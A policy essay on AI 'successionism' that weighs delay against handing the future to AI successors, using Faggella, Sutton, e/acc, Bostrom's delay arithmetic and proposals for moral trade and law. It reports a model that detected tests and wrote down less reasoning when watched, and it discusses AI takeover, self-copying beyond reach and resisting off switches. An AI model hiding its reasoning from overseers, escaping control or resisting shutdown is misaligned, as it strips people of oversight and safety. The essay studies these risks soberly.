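Daniel Faggella is the most willing to see governments step in. In *The International Governance of AI*, he calls an arms race the default for new technologies and warns that a war in the era of human-level AI could end in human extinction. He wants a global body that would keep a "map" of the futures open to humanity, with support from citizens as well as leaders. It would also set standards for building AI and catch anyone who stockpiled it or developed it recklessly. He thinks humanity may be able to slow the evolution of intelligence but can't stop it.

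Faggella has also used his podcast to interview people who want coordination. In the episode *Aza Raskin*, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology argues that new forms of power set off harmful races unless people coordinate. In *Brad Carson*, the former congressman who opposed Faggella in New York discusses how to compete with China civilly.

But Faggella's essay also contains doubts that could lead him to welcome the race he warns about. He thinks agreement on humanity's ultimate goals is probably impossible, and he suggests that an ungoverned conflict might produce a far more capable AI, one better able to survive and populate the galaxy. He counts capability and survival among the marks of a worthy successor. He would be a more reliable partner if he gave most weight to consciousness, which, Vox reports, he described to his New York audience as a flame that humanity carries for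 now.

Sutton distrusts nearly everything that Faggella's global body would do. In *The future of AI*, he says that people should avoid centralized control based on fear or safety and seek "decentralized cooperation" instead. His examples of such control in a 2025 speech, reported in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, included letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power and attempts to align AI with people's goals. He compared them to tariffs and restrictions on speech. According to the National University of Singapore, he warned there that central control would hold back cooperation, which he called "the source of all that is good in the world". He doesn't want an off switch either. Landymore quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

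Sutton would probably reject a treaty with inspectors, but a pact that developers joined freely would be the decentralized cooperation he recommends. He also told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because people who want different futures then conflict. That objection applies equally to a lab that imposes AI rule and a government that forbids it. An AI that took over the world would exercise more centralized control than any regulator. But Sutton may ask for less consent than his critics would, since he added that most people have never had much influence over who controls atomic bombs.

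The founders of e/acc leave the least room for agreement. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos (the pen name of Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord (2022) argue that civilization is too complex and chaotic for any authority to steer, and that markets will find better uses for a new technology than regulators can. They also argue that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence (minds without consciousness), because such minds would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. If they are right, humanity's successor will be conscious without anyone having to ensure it, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

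Jezos and bayeslord's argument is weak. They assume, without showing, that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough. Evolution favors whatever copies itself, and bacteria have flourished for billions of years without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. Even if conscious minds would win in the end, an unconscious one could kill everybody first. Nor does a tendency in nature oblige anyone to help it along. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back.

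Judging by their own words, Faggella could accept a delay, and Sutton might accept one that developers adopted voluntarily. Verdon would have to give up his claim about zombies before he could accept either. He and bayeslord like the idea of many small states with different systems of government competing for members, but this would offer little protection if one careless state could build an AI that endangered all the others.

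### What a delay would cost

In his astronomical waste argument of 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many possible lives we lose by delaying space settlement. He put the number of stars in our supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in all. Each century's delay in settling the supercluster therefore means losing about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

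Bostrom concluded that raising the chance of a good future matters more than reaching it sooner, even though these figures seem to favor speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts T years, a delay of d years loses d/T of it, while raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is worth 0.01 of it. The two are equal when d = 0.01T, which is ten million years if T is a billion. A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

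For anyone who thinks on this scale, the length of the delay hardly matters compared with its effect on the odds of a good outcome. A delay could lower those odds if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, or if a war destroyed civilization in the meantime. A successionist can raise these objections in good faith, but the two sides would then be arguing about how to organize a delay, which is a much easier subject than the destiny of life.

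People who care only about those alive today have more reason to hurry. Bostrom observed that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average living person, a huge loss but roughly comparable to the harm from poverty or disease. People hoping new technology will extend their lives can't wait long for it. A successionist who tells everyone to take the cosmic view therefore has less reason to rush than a cancer patient.

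Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in 2025 predicted dire outcomes from AI. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* describes the project's preferred plan as a deal between the United States and China and objects to the accompanying economic forecasts, which include 50% growth in 2032 and a fall in employment to 12%.

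The 2040 date should not trouble successionists much, since it isn't late by the standard of what two of them once forecast. Faggella wrote in his essay that he expected super-powerful AI to become viable between 2040 and 2060, and BetaKit reports that Sutton gave a 50% chance of something resembling human-level AI by 2040. Progress has since been faster than either forecast implied, so both men might feel they were giving something up by accepting that date.

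### Whether it matters which successor we get

Bostrom's calculation changes if, as Matthew Barnett argues, an AI takeover would leave a valuable civilization behind. If that civilization is worth v, on a scale where the future people hope for if AI goes well is worth 1, then a delay that makes takeover one percentage point less likely gains 0.01(1 − v) instead of 0.01. The table gives this gain in millionths of the hoped-for future's value. Waiting ten years loses about 0.01 of a millionth.

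| Value of the AI civilization (v) | Gain from the delay | Is ten years' delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No, by a tiny margin |
| 1.5 | −5,000 | No |

Even if v is 0.99, the gain is ten thousand times the cost. Barnett's reply therefore defeats the long-run case for delay only if the AI civilization would be no more than very slightly worse than the alternative. If v is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is 1 and the gain disappears.

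But someone who believes those odds should care a lot about which of the two successors takes over. Suppose AI is certain to take over and a delay raises the chance of the better successor from 50% to 51%. The average value then rises from 1 to 1.02, a gain of 20,000 millionths, which is twice the largest gain in the table. So a person who puts AIs first can still have a strong reason to wait.

Both sides should want more time if the successor's value depends on how people build it. If every likely successor would be about equally good, as Jezos and bayeslord suppose, a successionist gains nothing by waiting.

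The two sides would still disagree about how to use the time. Both would benefit from learning how to give an AI particular values and how to check that it has them. Better ways to restrain an AI would help only people who want humans to stay in charge, and Sutton would object to such restraints.

### What the terms might be

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term moral trade for a bargain between people with different values in which each concedes what matters less to them. A vegetarian might donate to a charity that fights poverty if a friend who cares more about poverty stops eating meat. Both then think the world is better than before, although neither has persuaded the other.

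Successionists and their opponents may gain much more by dividing the future than by fighting over it. Suppose a successionist places 95% of the future's value in distant stars and 5% in our solar system, while his opponent has the opposite priorities. If they fight for everything with equal chances of winning, each can expect 50 points out of 100. If the fight also has a one-in-five chance of ruining everything, that falls to 40. If the successionist's AIs get the stars and humans keep the solar system, each side gets 95. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom's estimate of ten trillion stars shows how little a successionist might give up by leaving one of them to us.

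| Term | What people who want humanity to survive would get | What successionists would get |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes an irreversible step without broad consent | A veto over a takeover | A legitimate way to make their case |
| Researchers test what would make a successor valuable | Time, and protection from a worthless successor | A serious inquiry into whether AIs can matter morally |
| Humanity's survival is guaranteed whatever else people build | Their lives and their descendants' lives | Less resistance to building other kinds of minds |

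The first term would need to define an irreversible step. Giving an AI power that nobody could take back would qualify, and so would releasing one that could copy itself beyond anyone's reach. Broad consent would have to mean something like repeated votes in most countries, perhaps several years apart, and much more than the approval of a few companies. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, makes a more modest request for lengthy discussions with a representative group of people before any replacement. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, which should commit him to something similar.

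The second term is hard to carry out because there is no agreed test for consciousness, let alone for worth. An essay from Forethought argues that developers should build AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that humans should eventually hand off to such AIs because they are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people. An examiner could test for this openness by checking whether an AI changes its mind for good reasons and resists bad ones.

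But an AI may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after they told it that somebody was reading. If testers can't establish that such a system is safe, they are a long way from establishing that it deserves to replace humanity.

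Chakrabarti offers several reasons for the third term that don't depend on humans being special. A successor that kept us alive could still learn something from us later, and preserving humanity might take fewer resources than bringing it back. Other powerful beings, if there are any, would have more reason to trust a successor that had spared its creators. The letter also promises kind treatment to any AI its writers believe has moral standing. Many people who want humanity to survive could make the same promise without giving up much.

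The guarantee conflicts with Forethought's idea, however. An AI that revises its priorities in response to moral arguments might find one for breaking its makers' promise. Successionists would have to accept that human survival is exempt from such revision, and some would consider that exemption the favoritism they object to.

### Why a bargain might fail

The people with the most to lose would have no part in negotiating an agreement. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Lab leaders and successionists have no authority to settle the matter for them. After the New York symposium, Vox's reporter met a biologist who wanted AI to control its own evolution and ours, and who expected only a select group of people to survive. He might accept a guarantee that "humanity" would survive if it covered only that group. Any guarantee worth having must explicitly cover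 everyone alive, including people who want nothing to do with AI.

Promises would also be hard to check. Ord points out that in a moral trade, each party has to trust that the other will do what he promised and that he wouldn't have done it anyway. Someone who never expected superintelligence before 2040 gives up little by promising to wait until then. Outsiders also may not see a secret training run inside a company. And a promise by the people who build an AI doesn't bind the AI, which might be powerful enough to ignore it.

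Bargaining can also reward threats. If a government paid one lab not to build a dangerous system, other labs would have a reason to announce similar plans. Saying that you don't care whether humanity survives would make your threat more believable, so buying off people who say this would encourage more of them to speak up. One way to avoid this is to refuse to pay developers for not doing things they have no right to do, since they give up nothing they were entitled to. A lab could still be rewarded for sharing its safety research or giving outsiders more access than the law required.

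Someone who wants every human dead has the least to gain from bargaining. In the race model, the team that welcomed disaster would not value a guarantee of survival. An efilist wants all life to end, so a galaxy full of conscious machines would horrify him, and he might support a ban on building them. But he would never agree to the term that protects humans.

Successionists who only write and lecture have no AI project to slow down, but they can offer their influence over people who do. If Faggella told an audience of lab researchers that a race would probably produce an unworthy successor, some of them might take this more seriously from him than from someone who rejects their whole outlook. He could say this without giving up any of his beliefs, and nobody would have to offer him anything in return.

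### What a law could do instead

If a binding law held every developer to the same safety standard, officials wouldn't have to rely on anyone's promises or judge whether a successionist was sincere. The law would also restrain developers who fear extinction but take risks because their rivals do. These developers probably far outnumber the successionists.

Voluntary restraint is unreliable. Rodriguez notes that a company loses customers, investors and researchers each week it holds back, so no company wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A law binding both companies would remove that excuse. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo as saying that some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable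 to stop on their own.

Legislators would still have to decide what to require. The same article describes a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI for keeping AI under human control. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, asks first for reports to the government on how much of AI development the companies have automated. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, which would make it hard to enforce a limit on how fast it advances. The program also discusses who could be trusted to inspect the labs, and why no arrangement would last without legislation.

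Governments can also use their power badly. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomes the US government's decision in June 2026 to halt an Anthropic model through export controls. He thinks the government did it "like a clown show" and for bad motives, but he values the proof that it can stop a company. Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts who interviewed him, agreed that the industry had been deluded in thinking it was untouchable, but worried about "a small tyranny" in which officials punish companies selectively. Sutton would see this as the danger he has been warning about. A published standard that courts could enforce equally against every company would answer much of his complaint, though not his objection to control itself.

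The political obstacles are large. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A national law can't reach a developer in another country, so governments would have to bargain with each other. But unlike private successionists, they can send inspectors, impose penalties and answer to some of the people whose survival is at stake.

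If successionists found good evidence that a particular AI deserved to share or inherit the future, they could ask voters to change the law. Faggella's plan for a global body with public support would require much the same. Anyone who refused to wait for voters' approval would show that he had never wanted a voluntary succession.
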